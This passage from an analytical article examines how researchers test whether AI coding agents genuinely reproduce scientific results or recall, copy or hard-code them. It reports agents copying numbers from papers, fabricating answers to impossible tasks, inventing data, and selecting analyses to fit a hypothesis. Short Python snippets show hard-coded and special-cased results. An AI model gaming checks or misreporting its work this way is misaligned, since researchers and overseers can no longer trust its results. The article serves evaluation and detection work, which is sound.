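Seeing the data can also help a model recall a published answer. In an ordinary run, the agent sees file names, column names and the results of its own calculations, none of which it has in the closed-book probe. A model that cannot recall the number of Gaia stars when asked might recognize 864,268 as the published count after its code returns a number close to it. An agent that works for hours has many such opportunities. A tester could measure part of this effect by adding a third condition, in which the model sees the list of files and the first few rows of each table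 but cannot run code. If it gets more answers right than in the closed-book probe, the data are helping it recall or guess them.

The probe can also overstate recall, because a model may infer a correct answer from its general knowledge of the field and from the masked paper, which still includes the methods and any numbers that are not targets. A model familiar with earlier estimates of the Sun's height could come close to 20.8 parsecs without remembering Bennett and Bovy's result. Inference can produce many correct answers in some fields. On one set of questions in single-cell biology, accuracy without any data was 83%. Letting the models reason raised the closed-book rate for all five models in the table, as expected if they inferred some answers. But the increases were between 0.1 and 1.3 points, and reasoning might also help a model recall a number.

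The difference between recall and inference hardly matters when judging a single match, since either way the model could have produced the number without analysing the data. It matters when choosing a remedy, because using a paper published after the training cutoff prevents the model from recalling the results but not from inferring predictable ones. Comparing the model with one whose training ended before the paper came out can help to tell recall from inference, as with the questions about US growth. The two models would need to be about equally capable, which is hard to arrange when one is much newer.

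### Newer models

The score of 22% is weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026. Ye and colleagues used a simple scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a better one can make a large difference. On *CORE-Bench Hard*, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code than with the organizers' own scaffold, especially after the organizers corrected some grading errors. There appear to be no published ReplicationBench scores or closed-book rates for the leading models of 2026. Harbor's version makes it easier to run 90 of the tasks on new agents, but its page gives no results.

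Anyone who tests a newer model will need to run the probe again, because the benchmark is also a possible source of contamination. Ye's dataset card for *ReplicationBench* lists the original papers, the masked papers and the grading guidelines among the public files, so comparing the two versions of a paper shows which values the tasks ask for. Ye and colleagues also print the Gaia task in their paper, with its expected answer of 864,268. A model trained on that text could get the answer right without having been trained on Bennett and Bovy's paper about stellar motions, where the number was an obscure detail.

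## Forty-eight social science papers rebuilt with the results hidden

ReplicationBench gave its agents each paper with the target values masked. Kohler and colleagues instead had agents rebuild each paper's tables from the raw data and a description of the methods, without seeing the paper.

The test used 48 papers from leading economics and political science journals, most published in 2021 and 2022. The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published studies, had already reproduced the papers' results exactly with the original code. A correct analysis can therefore reach the published values, except where the public data are incomplete.

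### What the agent receives

One language model reads the paper and the authors' data and code. It lists the files to merge, the rows to drop and the regression behind each column of each table. Its instructions forbid passing on coefficients, standard errors, p-values or hints about the direction of any result. It also copies each table's row and column labels and leaves the result cells blank.

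A separate agent with no web access gets the methods summary, the data and the blank tables, and writes Python scripts to fill in the tables. A program then compares each cell with the published one. For tables that match poorly, another agent compares the new code with the original and looks for the cause.

This separation protects against copying better than masking does, because the agent never reads the paper's discussion of its results. It protects much less against recall, because the agent's instructions begin with the paper's title and research questions, which are good cues for a model that has memorized the findings. The papers and their code had also been public for years before developers trained the models.

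### Grades and results

Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of scaffold and model, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight model GLM-5. These models date from early 2026, so current ones would probably do better.

Each cell gets a letter grade based on its percentage difference from the published value, with separate rules for values close to zero. The table shows what the grades would mean for the tutoring trial, whose published effect was 4.2 points.

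| Grade | Difference from the published value | Answers that would earn it |
|---|---|---|
| A | under 2% | 4.12 to 4.28 |
| B | under 20% | 3.4 to 5.0 |
| C | under 40% | 2.6 to 5.8 |
| D | under 60% | 1.7 to 6.7 |
| E | 60% or more, or the wrong sign | anything else |
| F | no answer | blank |

A table's grade is the average over its cells, excluding blank ones. No agent earned an A on more than about a quarter of its tables, or an A or B on more than about 60%. Over 40% of the coefficients that the strongest agents produced matched the published values exactly after rounding.

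The agents did better on looser measures. Between 75% and 91% of their coefficients had the same sign as the original, depending on the agent. For the best combination, GPT-5.4 in a scaffold called OpenCode, over 80% of coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval, compared with more than half for the worst agent.

An agent can easily satisfy both measures without a correct analysis. Always guessing "positive" would get 68% of the signs right, so a correct sign on one coefficient favors a correct analysis over that guess by a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.68, or about 1.5. The percentages also leave out coefficients that an agent failed to produce. OpenCode with GPT-5.4 produced 86% of the coefficients it had to rebuild, so it got the right sign on about 78% of the full set.

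The interval is a strict test only when the original estimate is precise. If a paper reports an effect of 0.8 with a standard error of 1.0, the interval runs from about −1.2 to 2.8, so an answer of zero falls inside it. Zero also falls inside the interval for every other coefficient that is not significant at the 5% level.

### Checking for forbidden files

The original papers and code were on the same machine as the agents, outside the folder the agents were allowed to work in, so Kohler and colleagues checked the logs afterwards. A program extracted every web address and absolute file path (one that starts from the top of the file system) and sorted them into allowed and forbidden. A small model, GPT-5.4-mini, also read each log for signs that the agent had looked up results, opened the paper or read the original code.

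The model flagged too many runs. The researchers inspected the severe cases by hand and reran any that were real breaches, but they don't report how many breaches they found. The program's search would miss a command such as `cat ../paper.pdf`, because it contains no absolute path. Keeping the paper and code on another machine would have made most of this audit unnecessary.

Other work shows that agents sometimes copy published results when they can find them. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) examined 30 scripts that copied a table's results instead of computing them. In 12, the agent took the numbers from result files stored with the authors' code, and in seven it converted the paper's PDF to text. In three it worked out the hidden values from the surrounding paragraphs, and in one it downloaded the preprint. An agent confined to Kohler and colleagues' folder, with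 no web access, would have had none of this material.

### Hard-coding and special-casing

The second audit looked for hard-coding. GPT-5.4-mini read each run's scripts and searched for numbers that appear in the output as results but have no path of computation from the data. For the tutoring trial, the simplest case would be a script that fits the model and then ignores it:

```python
model = fit(pupils)
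effect = 4.2
```

The number can also sit in a fallback that takes effect only if the analysis crashes:

```python
try:
    effect = fit(pupils).params["tutored"]
except Exception:
    effect = 4.2
```

The audit flagged 42 of 335 runs as not clean (37 of 336 in another version of the paper). The flagged runs averaged a grade of 2.55 on a scale where A is 5 and E is 1, compared with 3.03 for clean runs. If agents had mostly been typing in correctly remembered results, the flagged runs should have scored higher. But an agent may be more likely to type in numbers when its analysis is going badly, so a flagged run could score low even if the typed numbers raised its grade. Regrading the flagged runs without the typed cells would show how much those cells contributed.

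Special-casing is harder to spot, because the code can contain a working analysis. In this example, the script returns the published value if the table has the trial's exact shape, 2,317 rows and 14 columns:

```python
if pupils.shape == (2317, 14):
    effect = 4.2
else:
    effect = fit(pupils).params["tutored"]
```

A branch can also change the method instead of the answer. Suppose the study excluded school 31, where the tutors never turned up. The next script drops that school only if the data contain a column whose name is peculiar to this trial:

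```python
if "hrs_wk_v2" in pupils.columns:
    pupils = pupils[pupils["school"] != 31]
effect = fit(pupils).params["tutored"]
```

This script computes the right answer for the trial. If next year's data had a slightly different column name, it would keep a school with the same problem and give no warning.

### Reading the code and rerunning it

A careful reader could find all four of these problems, but models that read code wrongly accept some scripts and wrongly reject others. The judge in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* accepted three of the 30 copied scripts as real reproductions. It also rejected a genuine script that ended by printing a saved results file.

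An agent can run a full analysis on numbers it made up. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was pooling the results of several growth trials. It could not read one trial's tables because they were images, so it made up average weights from fragments of text and an assumed baseline. In its comments, the agent called this step a reconstruction. It then ran a standard meta-analysis and reported effect sizes with confidence intervals. A reader who checked only the statistical code would have found nothing wrong.

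The tester can instead rerun the finished script on altered data. Suppose the tester adds two points to every tutored pupil's score. In a linear regression, the estimated effect should rise by exactly two, to 6.2. The tester can make this change in two copies of the data, one that keeps the table's layout and another that also removes a few pupils from school 31 and renames columns the analysis doesn't use. The right answer is 6.2 in both, because the study excludes that school.

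| What the script does | Output with the layout kept | Output with the layout changed |
|---|---|---|
| Always reports 4.2 | 4.2 (caught) | 4.2 (caught) |
| Reports 4.2 if the table has the trial's shape | 4.2 (caught) | 6.2 if the underlying analysis is sound |
| Drops school 31 only if it finds the column name | 6.2 (missed) | a wrong number (caught) |
| Uses settings that the agent chose because they gave 4.2 | 6.2 (missed) | close to 6.2 (usually missed) |

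The test needs one copy of the data that keeps the original layout, to expose an answer stored for a familiar table, and another with a changed layout, to show what the code does with an unfamiliar one. A script can also identify the data by a detail the tester didn't think to change, such as the first pupil's identification number.

### Choosing the analysis that gives the remembered number

Reading or rerunning the code is not a good way to catch the case in the last row of the table, because each setting may be defensible and the final script computes everything from the data. Ding and colleagues similarly point out that when code is released, an agent that reproduced a number and one that only wrote plausible code can leave identical files. The record of the run may show discarded attempts, but honest debugging also produces them.

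In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex test, 20 times each, whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded in two runs that it does. When the prompt asked for the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code reached that conclusion in 18 runs, although its estimates as a whole had barely changed. Codex's count rose only from three runs to five. In most of the 18 runs, Claude Code had not set out in advance what would count as support, so readers had no stated rule to check.

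A better way to detect such choices is to rerun the agent as well as its code. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) developed a way to do this for tests of statistical significance. They first asked two models for "one compelling, defensible finding" from simulated data with no real effects. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. An analysis fixed in advance would do so about 5% of the time.

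Their method starts from the analysis that the agent chose. The tester draws many smaller samples from the data and runs the agent's code on each. In some samples the result looks at least as significant as the original, and in the rest it looks weaker. The tester then gives samples of both kinds to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, and counts how often they choose the same analysis again. If p is the reported p-value, a the rate of choosing it again on the favourable samples and b the rate on the others, then:

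corrected p = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often on favourable samples and on the others, a equals b and the p-value stays the same. If it reports p = 0.04 but chooses the analysis again on 80% of favourable samples and 30% of the others, the corrected value is 0.10. An agent's description of its own restraint is a poor substitute for this test. Gunsilius and colleagues found that, in one application, GPT-6 Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its search.

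A tester could adapt the idea to test for recall by sorting the samples according to whether the chosen analysis gives a number near 4.2. An agent that follows the methods description should keep its analysis in both groups, but one aiming for a remembered value should tend to change it when the result is not near 4.2. This would take many runs per paper, and nobody appears to have tried it. It would detect only whether the agent selects an analysis for its result. Coding mistakes would go unnoticed, because Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the agent implements its chosen analysis correctly.

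### Is a remembered result hard to turn into code?

Kohler and colleagues argue that recall is unlikely to explain their agents' success, because a model would have to turn a remembered number into a working program. Remembering the original code would help less, too, since the agents write Python and most of that code is in Stata or R. Kohler and colleagues also found no significant difference between papers from before and after the training cutoff, though they compared only ten papers.

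An experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues tests this argument fairly directly. They asked agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 paper on immigration and welfare at five levels of information. At one level, the agents had the model specification and the published results, but no code. They did not need to remember the answers, so the remaining difficulty was writing an analysis that produced them.

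Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the coefficients exactly, which supports Kohler and colleagues. Codex averaged 39.4%, up from 1.1% when it had only the methods, but its five runs varied widely. Two matched at least 95.8%, and others were near zero. Alizadeh and colleagues think the successful runs may have hit on the original Stata routine and its rounding. It is unclear whether seeing the results helped Codex find that routine, but a model that has the answer evidently can't always write code that produces it.

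However, that experiment counted a match only if the odds ratio and a test statistic agreed to three decimals and the significance marker also agreed. An agent can reach a remembered number more easily when the tolerance is wide. If each faulty analysis has an independent 2% chance of falling within the tolerance, an agent that tries 35 has about an even chance of at least one match. Real attempts resemble one another, so the chance would usually be lower, but an agent can also move towards the target instead of trying analyses at random.

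The argument also leaves out two easier ways a model could use memory. It could hard-code a memorized result, which takes one line in any language. It could also reuse the original code, or a detail from it, if it had memorized that instead of the result. Translating a few lines of Stata into Python is routine for these models.

In one of Kohler and colleagues' examples, a paper on the US Congress did not say how its data coded political parties. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrat, the usual convention, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode assumed 200. The original code used 200, so GPT-5.4 got the better grade. It may have worked this out from the data, guessed, or remembered the original code, and it would have received the same grade in each case.

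Repeated runs give better evidence against widespread recall. Kohler and colleagues had two agents rebuild 20 papers three times each. Between 25% and 32% of the coefficients differed between runs by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. An agent that was recalling a number, or adjusting its analysis to reach one, should have produced about the same estimate each time. The repeated runs are little help in explaining the coefficients that stayed the same and matched the paper, because both recall and correct analysis would produce that pattern.

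### When a mismatch is the paper's fault

The party-code example also shows that a sound analysis can fail to match the published result. When Kohler and colleagues traced the causes of poor grades, the most common was that the paper left out or misstated something its code did. Agents' own errors came second, and were a fairly small part of the total for the strongest agents. These shares are rough because a model assigned the causes. People who checked a sample agreed that 49 of 53 differences were real, but confirmed the stated cause in only 33 of those 49.

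*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives a different breakdown of causes for 420 claims, from 20 papers, that its system failed to reproduce. Vague descriptions of the analysis accounted for 11.2% and agents' errors for 11.4%. The shares depend on the papers and on how the researchers define each cause, but in both studies many mismatches were not caused by a bad analysis.

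Alizadeh and colleagues identified the missing details in the immigration paper. Neither the text nor the supplement explained four choices:

- how to treat the code 999,996, which means "no answer" in the 1996 income data
- whether people outside the labour force count as self-employed
- how to fit each survey's education codes into three categories
- which country to leave out as the baseline

The runs differed in how they settled these four points, and the number of respondents varied by up to about 1,000. With the original code, which resolves all four, both agents matched every coefficient and all but one significance marker, which the paper had misprinted.

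Suppose each of the four choices had two equally reasonable options, and an exact match required the authors' choice on all of them. A competent analyst who had to guess would match one time in 16. With that value of s in the earlier calculation, even prior odds and no recall, the pipeline would still have a 49% chance of being sound after a miss, so a miss would be almost no evidence against it. A match would be some evidence that the pipeline is sound, with a likelihood ratio of about three. But a model that remembers the authors' code would match far more often than an analyst who has to guess, so a match that depends on several undocumented choices is also a reason to suspect recall.

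A tester can reduce the ambiguity by reading the original code and adding the missing choices to the methods description. Giving the agent the code would remove all of the ambiguity, but the agent could then match every number by running that code instead of writing its own.

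## SocSci-Repro-Bench: studies that cannot be reproduced and studies published after training

An agent that has the authors' code no longer has to guess how they coded a variable, but it still has to get old scripts to run, find the right number in the output and notice if something is missing. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested agents on this kind of reproduction in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (June 2026), using a benchmark called SocSci-Repro-Bench. A few of its tasks are impossible with the files provided, which makes it easier to catch an agent that takes its answers from somewhere else.

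### The benchmark

SocSci-Repro-Bench has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues ran each paper's code three times by hand and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. If an agent fails to reproduce one of these results, the paper is unlikely to be the cause.

The agents receive the data and code but not the paper, and they have no web access. Three research assistants removed authors' names, titles and other identifying details from the files, and deleted saved results and preregistrations. Claude Code then searched the folders and found details they had missed, such as names in file paths and links to personal repositories.

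In 89 tasks, the agent has to report an estimate, such as a coefficient to three decimal places. In another 87, it has to say what a plot shows, such as which measure has the highest coefficient. There are also 29 yes-or-no questions, six questions about details such as axis labels, and ten tasks that cannot be done. A correct yes-or-no answer is weak evidence that the analysis was correct. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) found that models often reached a study's conclusion without recovering its exact effect size.

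Averaged over three runs, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right on 78.0% of the papers, compared with 35.8% for Codex. Much of the gap comes from scripts that Codex could not get to run, often because a package was missing or a file path existed only on the author's computer. Codex gave no answer on 17.8% of the tasks, while Claude Code answered all of them.

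### Tasks with no answer

One of the ten impossible tasks comes from a study of cheating in online surveys, which had a German and an American sample. The agent has to report the share of American respondents who cheated on at least one question, or "No Data" if the data are missing. The public files contain only the German sample, so the right answer is "No Data". In a second task, the agent has to report the same share for the German sample, which is 0.236. Both tasks mention the "No Data" option, so an agent cannot tell from the wording which one is impossible.

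On an ordinary task, an agent that computes the published value gives the same answer as one that borrows it. On an impossible task, their answers differ. If an agent reports the paper's figure for the American sample, it must have copied it, remembered it or guessed it, because the files contain nothing to compute it from. If it reports 0.236, it has used the wrong sample. (A paper whose published number is wrong can separate computed answers from borrowed ones in a similar way.)

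Both agents answered all ten tasks correctly in every run when they had only the data and code. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues then repeated the test with the paper's PDF in the folder, and later added a prompt that encouraged the agents to match the paper.

| Materials and prompt | All tasks, Claude Code | All tasks, Codex | Impossible tasks, Claude Code | Impossible tasks, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
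| Data and code only | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| With the paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| With the paper and the prompt to match it | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

With the paper attached, Claude Code gave 11 wrong answers in 30 attempts (ten tasks, each run three times) and Codex gave three in 30. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues conclude that the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of recognizing that the data were missing.

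The overall scores alone would not have revealed this, because both rose slightly. The paper may have helped the agents legitimately, for example by showing which script to run first. But copying could also raise scores on the possible tasks, and the scores alone cannot show which happened.

Every attempt at an analysis must fail on the impossible tasks, so they also give rough values of r for copying, 0.37 for Claude Code and 0.10 for Codex. Claude Code's r is close to the 0.33 estimated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ReplicationBench by comparing masked and unmasked papers. With the other quantities at the values used earlier, the likelihood ratio of a match when the paper is in the folder is about 2.5 for Claude Code and 8 for Codex. However, an agent with no number may be more likely to copy one than an agent whose buggy code returns a wrong number.

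The perfect scores without the paper are encouraging evidence against recall, but ten tasks are too few to show that r is small. A model that recalled the answer to a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of recalling none in ten. Repeating the same ten tasks adds little, because a model that does not remember a number in one run probably won't remember it in the next. A tester would need about 100 impossible tasks with no recalled answers to be 95% sure that r is below 3%, the level calculated earlier as necessary for a match to give 95% confidence.

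An agent could also get every impossible task right by answering "No Data" whenever it ran into trouble, so a tester has to mix these tasks with possible ones. Claude Code's high overall score shows that it did not answer this way. Codex gave up on many more tasks, which may have inflated its score on the impossible ones.

### A prompt that favours the published result

The third row of the table comes from a prompt written as if by the project's lead researcher. The prompt says that the team must report uncertainty accurately and transparently, and that the agent should therefore try other defensible analyses and select the results that "most closely align with the analyses reported in the original paper". A researcher could write this in good faith, and it does not ask the agent to invent anything.

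Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues report that under this prompt both agents used numbers from the paper to fabricate plausible answers to impossible tasks, and they treat both agents as sensitive to the wording. But giving the agents the paper lowered accuracy by itself, so the effect of the wording is the difference between the second and third rows. For Claude Code that difference is two more correct answers out of 30, which is probably noise. Codex went from three wrong answers to 12, so the wording seems to have affected only Codex.

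Codex's overall score also rose, from 65.4% to 74.1%, because the share of tasks it left unanswered fell from 12.2% to 0.5%. Under each prompt, about 74% of the answers it gave were right, so it was about as accurate on the tasks it had previously given up on as on the rest. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues suggest that the pressure made Codex keep working through errors. That may be right, but Codex was also borrowing numbers on the impossible tasks under the same prompt, and it could have done so whenever a script failed to run.

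### Papers published before and after the cutoff

If agents succeed by remembering papers, they should do worse on papers published after their training data ends. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues split the benchmark by publication date and found no meaningful difference in either agent's performance. The group sizes in this table come from the publication dates in their list of papers.

| Agent | Cutoff they used | Papers before and after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
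|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | April 2025 | 46 and 8 | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| Codex | May 2024 | 31 and 23 | 62.9% | 62.5% |

These cutoffs appear to be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* page lists a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025, 15 months later than the date used for Codex. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* also gives August 2025 for Opus 4.6. Of the 23 papers in Codex's later group, 17 came out by the end of that month, so GPT-5.3-Codex could have been trained on most of the later group as well as the earlier one. For Claude Code, the error affects only two of the eight later papers. That leaves six papers in the benchmark that came out after both models' training data end.

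Codex's overall score of 62.1% is lower than its score in either group, which cannot happen if the two groups contain all the tasks and each task counts equally. Some tasks may be missing from the two groups.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler and colleagues, 2026) used the correct cutoff, comparing five *Economic Journal* papers published before August 2025 with five published after. The journal's data editors had already checked that each paper's code produced its results. Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.6 nor Codex with GPT-5.4 showed a significant difference in average table grade between the two groups, though both did slightly better on the later papers.

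### How much recall these comparisons could miss

Comparing scores is a poor way to detect recall in an agent that rarely fails. Suppose Claude Code computes 93% of the answers correctly and reports a remembered value in 30% of the cases where its analysis fails. It would score 95.1% on papers it had seen and 93% on new ones. A tester would need about 2,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if the tasks were independent. The eight later papers contain about 33 tasks. At this rate of recall (r = 0.3), the likelihood ratio of a match is only about 3, so recall could seriously weaken the test without producing a visible gap in scores.

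Memory could have helped more in Kohler and colleagues' test, because their agents made more mistakes. But with five papers in each group, the average grades would have to differ by about two standard deviations for an 80% chance of a significant result, or roughly two letter grades if papers typically vary by one. Their result is evidence that the agents were not relying on memory for most of their answers, but it is only weak evidence against moderate amounts of recall.

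The two groups of papers may also differ in difficulty, because old code tends to break as software changes. One of Codex's failures on SocSci-Repro-Bench came from a script that used a function since removed from pandas, a Python library for handling tables. Problems like this lower scores on older papers and could cancel out any gain from memorization.

Difficulty can also increase with publication date. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recreate figures from machine learning papers published between 1990 and 2026. Every agent did worse on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen less text about recent papers and because recent experiments need more computing power. The second reason is unrelated to training data, so even a clear drop in performance after the training cutoff would not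 prove that a model had recalled the earlier results.

Comparing the model with an older one on the same tasks would also help. If the newer model has memorized results, its lead should be largest on papers published between the two models' training cutoffs. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex cannot be used for this comparison because their training data end in the same month.

Publication dates are also an unreliable guide to when results first became public. Economists often circulate working papers for years before a journal accepts them, so some of the five later *Economic Journal* papers may well have been online before August 2025. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues repeated their comparison using preprint dates and report a similar pattern, but that does not correct the wrong cutoffs.

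### Faraday and later training

The cutoff describes a model's main training. Developers usually train the model further afterward by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts. These tasks can come from published papers, and Kohler and colleagues note that their comparison cannot rule out that results leaked into a model at this stage.

Falck and colleagues trained Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters, in this way. They made 310 tasks from 100 papers by hiding one results figure at a time, and used 242 of the tasks for training. In each task, Faraday reads the paper without the figure and has an hour to run a version of the experiment, usually a smaller one, and draw the missing figure. It can use Codex to write code. A second model scores the attempt by comparing it with the original figure and inspecting the code, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

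Faraday's input does not include the hidden figure, but its score depends partly on how closely its own figure resembles the hidden one. Training ran for 659 steps of ten tasks each, so each task came up about 27 times, with eight attempts each time. Over those roughly 200 attempts, a model could learn by trial and error which result a particular paper is supposed to give. The judge also scores the method and penalizes cheating, which should make this less likely.

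Falck and colleagues do not show that Faraday learned any results this way. Leaked results cannot account for all of its success, because it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the 68 tasks held back for testing, compared with 73% of the training tasks. Leakage could explain some of the larger lead on the training tasks. But the training papers are about machine learning, while the test papers apply AI to other sciences, so Faraday's practice in machine learning could also explain it.

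Falck and colleagues also had a model rewrite ten papers to use different data or make a different claim, so that remembering the published result would help little. Faraday beat Codex on 19 of the 20 rewritten tasks. However, some of the rewritten papers reverse the original finding. For example, the original paper on Adam, a common method for training neural networks, shows that one step in the method is needed for stable training, and a rewritten version claims that the step is unnecessary. If an agent ran the original experiment honestly, its results might contradict the rewritten figure, so a high score on that kind of task could mean that the agent altered the experiment to match the paper's claim. Falck and colleagues caution that they never validated the judge on these tasks.

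Developers could produce many such tasks soon after the papers appear. Falck and colleagues estimate that three machine learning conferences alone could supply 36,000 a year. A paper published after a model's cutoff could therefore still be used in later training, before the model's release. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and the newest paper in SocSci-Repro-Bench dates from December 2025. Nothing suggests that Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on any of these papers, but a tester who wanted to rule this out would use only papers whose results first appeared after the model's release.

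### Naming the anonymized papers

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues also checked for recall by asking the agents to identify each study from its anonymized files. The agents had to give the title, authors, journal and year, or "NA" if they did not know. Claude Code got all four right for six of the 54 papers (11.1%), and Codex for none. The researchers infer that the agents rarely recognized the studies and so worked mainly by running the code.

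Codex named no study in full and still got 62.1% of the tasks right, so an agent can do much of this work without knowing where the files came from. But failing to name a study is weak evidence that a model does not remember its results.

Getting all four details right is a strict standard. Claude Code gave the exact title for ten papers (18.5%) and the right authors for 20.4%. An exact title is hard to guess, so Claude Code probably recognized at least ten studies, unless identifying text remained in the files. Codex answered "NA" for 92.6% of the authors, journals and years, but this may partly reflect caution, since it could decline to guess.

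A model may also recall a finding without recalling who published it. When Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues asked the agents to infer the studies' research questions from the same files, 73.5% of Claude Code's answers and 70.0% of Codex's matched the meaning of the questions human readers had identified. If a model infers that a study tested whether accuracy reminders reduce the sharing of false news, it may have learned the answer from the many papers on the subject. That would be enough for a yes-or-no task, but probably not for a coefficient to three decimals.

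Anonymizing studies seems to lower agents' accuracy. The same researchers gave both agents the 28 social science studies in CORE-Bench, first with titles and authors visible and then with identifying details removed. Accuracy fell from 100% to 88.9% for Claude Code and to 76.5% for Codex. Most of Codex's drop came from tasks it left unanswered, so the anonymizing may have broken some scripts or removed useful instructions. Claude Code left only 1.2% of tasks unanswered, so it gave wrong answers to about one in ten, all of which it had answered correctly when the titles and authors were visible.

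Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues take this as a sign that agents can retrieve answers when they know which study they are working on. The names may also have helped Claude Code understand what the code was for. But if memory explains the whole difference, Claude Code recalled the answer to every task it could not otherwise do. In that case r was close to 1, and a match on a named study was almost no evidence that Claude Code could do the analysis. The low recognition rate on SocSci-Repro-Bench is therefore little reassurance for checks that name the paper, such as the one by Kohler and colleagues.

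## Corrected papers and other cases where the published number is wrong

A check that names the paper can still separate analysis from recall if the paper's number is wrong. Suppose the tutoring trial reported 4.2 points because of a coding mistake, and a correct analysis of its data gives 3.1. An agent that answers 4.2 did not compute the answer correctly from the data. It remembered the number, copied it, or made the same mistake.

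This changes the earlier calculation. Let w be the chance that a broken pipeline reports the wrong published value, and k the chance that it reports the correction from memory. For an answer that matches the corrected value:

likelihood ratio = s / (k + (1 − w − k)g)

With s and g as before, w = 0.8 and k = 0, the ratio is about 238, compared with 1.2 for the same amount of recall on a correct paper. The ratio is higher because recall now leads a broken pipeline to the wrong answer. But if w is 0.7 and k is 0.1, the ratio falls to about 9, so a match is strong evidence only if the model is unlikely to know the correction.

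### Reinhart and Rogoff's study of debt and growth

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff grouped data on 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 by the ratio of public debt to GDP. They reported that growth averaged 2.8% a year when debt was between 60% and 90% of GDP, but −0.1% when it was above 90%. Politicians in the US and Europe cited the study when arguing for cuts to public debt.

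Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, recalculated the −0.1% as 2.2%. They could not reproduce the published figure from the data online, and traced the difference only after Reinhart sent them the working spreadsheet. It had four causes:

- The calculation left out Australia and Canada for 1946–50 and New Zealand for 1946–49. All three countries had debts above 90% of GDP in those years.
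- A formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
- Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's years first and then averaged the countries. New Zealand's one remaining year, with growth of −7.6%, therefore counted as much as Britain's 19 years, which averaged 2.4%.
- Somebody entered New Zealand's −7.6% as −7.9% in the summary sheet.

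Suppose a tester gives an agent the complete yearly data and asks for average growth when debt is above 90% of GDP. The growth figures in this table come from Herndon and colleagues. The third column counts country-years, each of which is one country in one year.

| Answer | How to get it from the data | Country-years | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | All data, each year counts equally | 110 | Correct analysis by the critics' method, or recall of the correction |
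| 1.9% | All data, each country counts equally | 110 | Correct analysis with the original weighting |
| 1.9% | Early years missing, each year counts equally | 96 | Lost or excluded rows |
| 1.9% | Five countries missing, each year counts equally | 75 | Lost countries |
| 1.7% | Early years and five countries missing, each year counts equally | 71 | Lost rows and countries |
| 1.4% | Five countries missing, each country counts equally | 75 | Lost countries, with the original weighting |
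| 0.3% | Early years missing, each country counts equally | 96 | The original authors' choices without the formula mistake |
| 0.0% | Early years and five countries missing, each country counts equally | 71 | The original authors' choices with the formula mistake |
| −0.1% | As for 0.0%, with New Zealand's growth mistyped | 71 | Almost certainly recall or copying |

An agent working from the yearly data has almost no way to compute −0.1%, because the typing error is not in those data. If the tester supplied the original spreadsheet, the agent could get −0.1% by rerunning it. The tolerance has to be tight, because the last two answers differ by only about 0.04 points before rounding.

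A correct analysis can produce the answer 1.9%, but so can either of two mistakes. The tester can tell these three cases apart by also asking how many country-years went into the average.

### A disputed correction

Not all economists accepted 2.2% as the right answer. Pollin (2014), in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication of Reinhart and Rogoff*, reports that Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but denied the other accusations. Correcting only the spreadsheet error gives 0.3%. Even Herndon and colleagues grant that the weighting is arguable, because growth in one year is related to growth in the next, so 19 British years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one year in New Zealand.

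A tester can avoid this dispute by specifying the method. If the instructions are to use every available year and count each country equally, the right answer is 1.9%, which is also less well known than 2.2%.

The larger problem with this example is that it is so famous. A Google Scholar search found more than 500 results for the original study before the critique appeared, and the critique set off a worldwide debate. The critique's abstract contains both 2.2% and −0.1%. A model could easily have memorized the correction, so an answer of 2.2% is little better as evidence than a match on any other famous paper. An answer of −0.1% would still reveal a problem, but a model that has memorized the correction is less likely to give it.

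### Errors that models are unlikely to know about

An obscure erratum is a better choice because fewer people repeat the correction. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched a sample of web text used to train models for passages that the editors of Internet standards had corrected. The uncorrected wording of 60 passages still appeared in pages collected more than a month after someone reported the error. The corrected wording appeared in later pages for only two of them. A large collection of scientific papers did not mention the retraction of about 79% of the retracted papers it contained.

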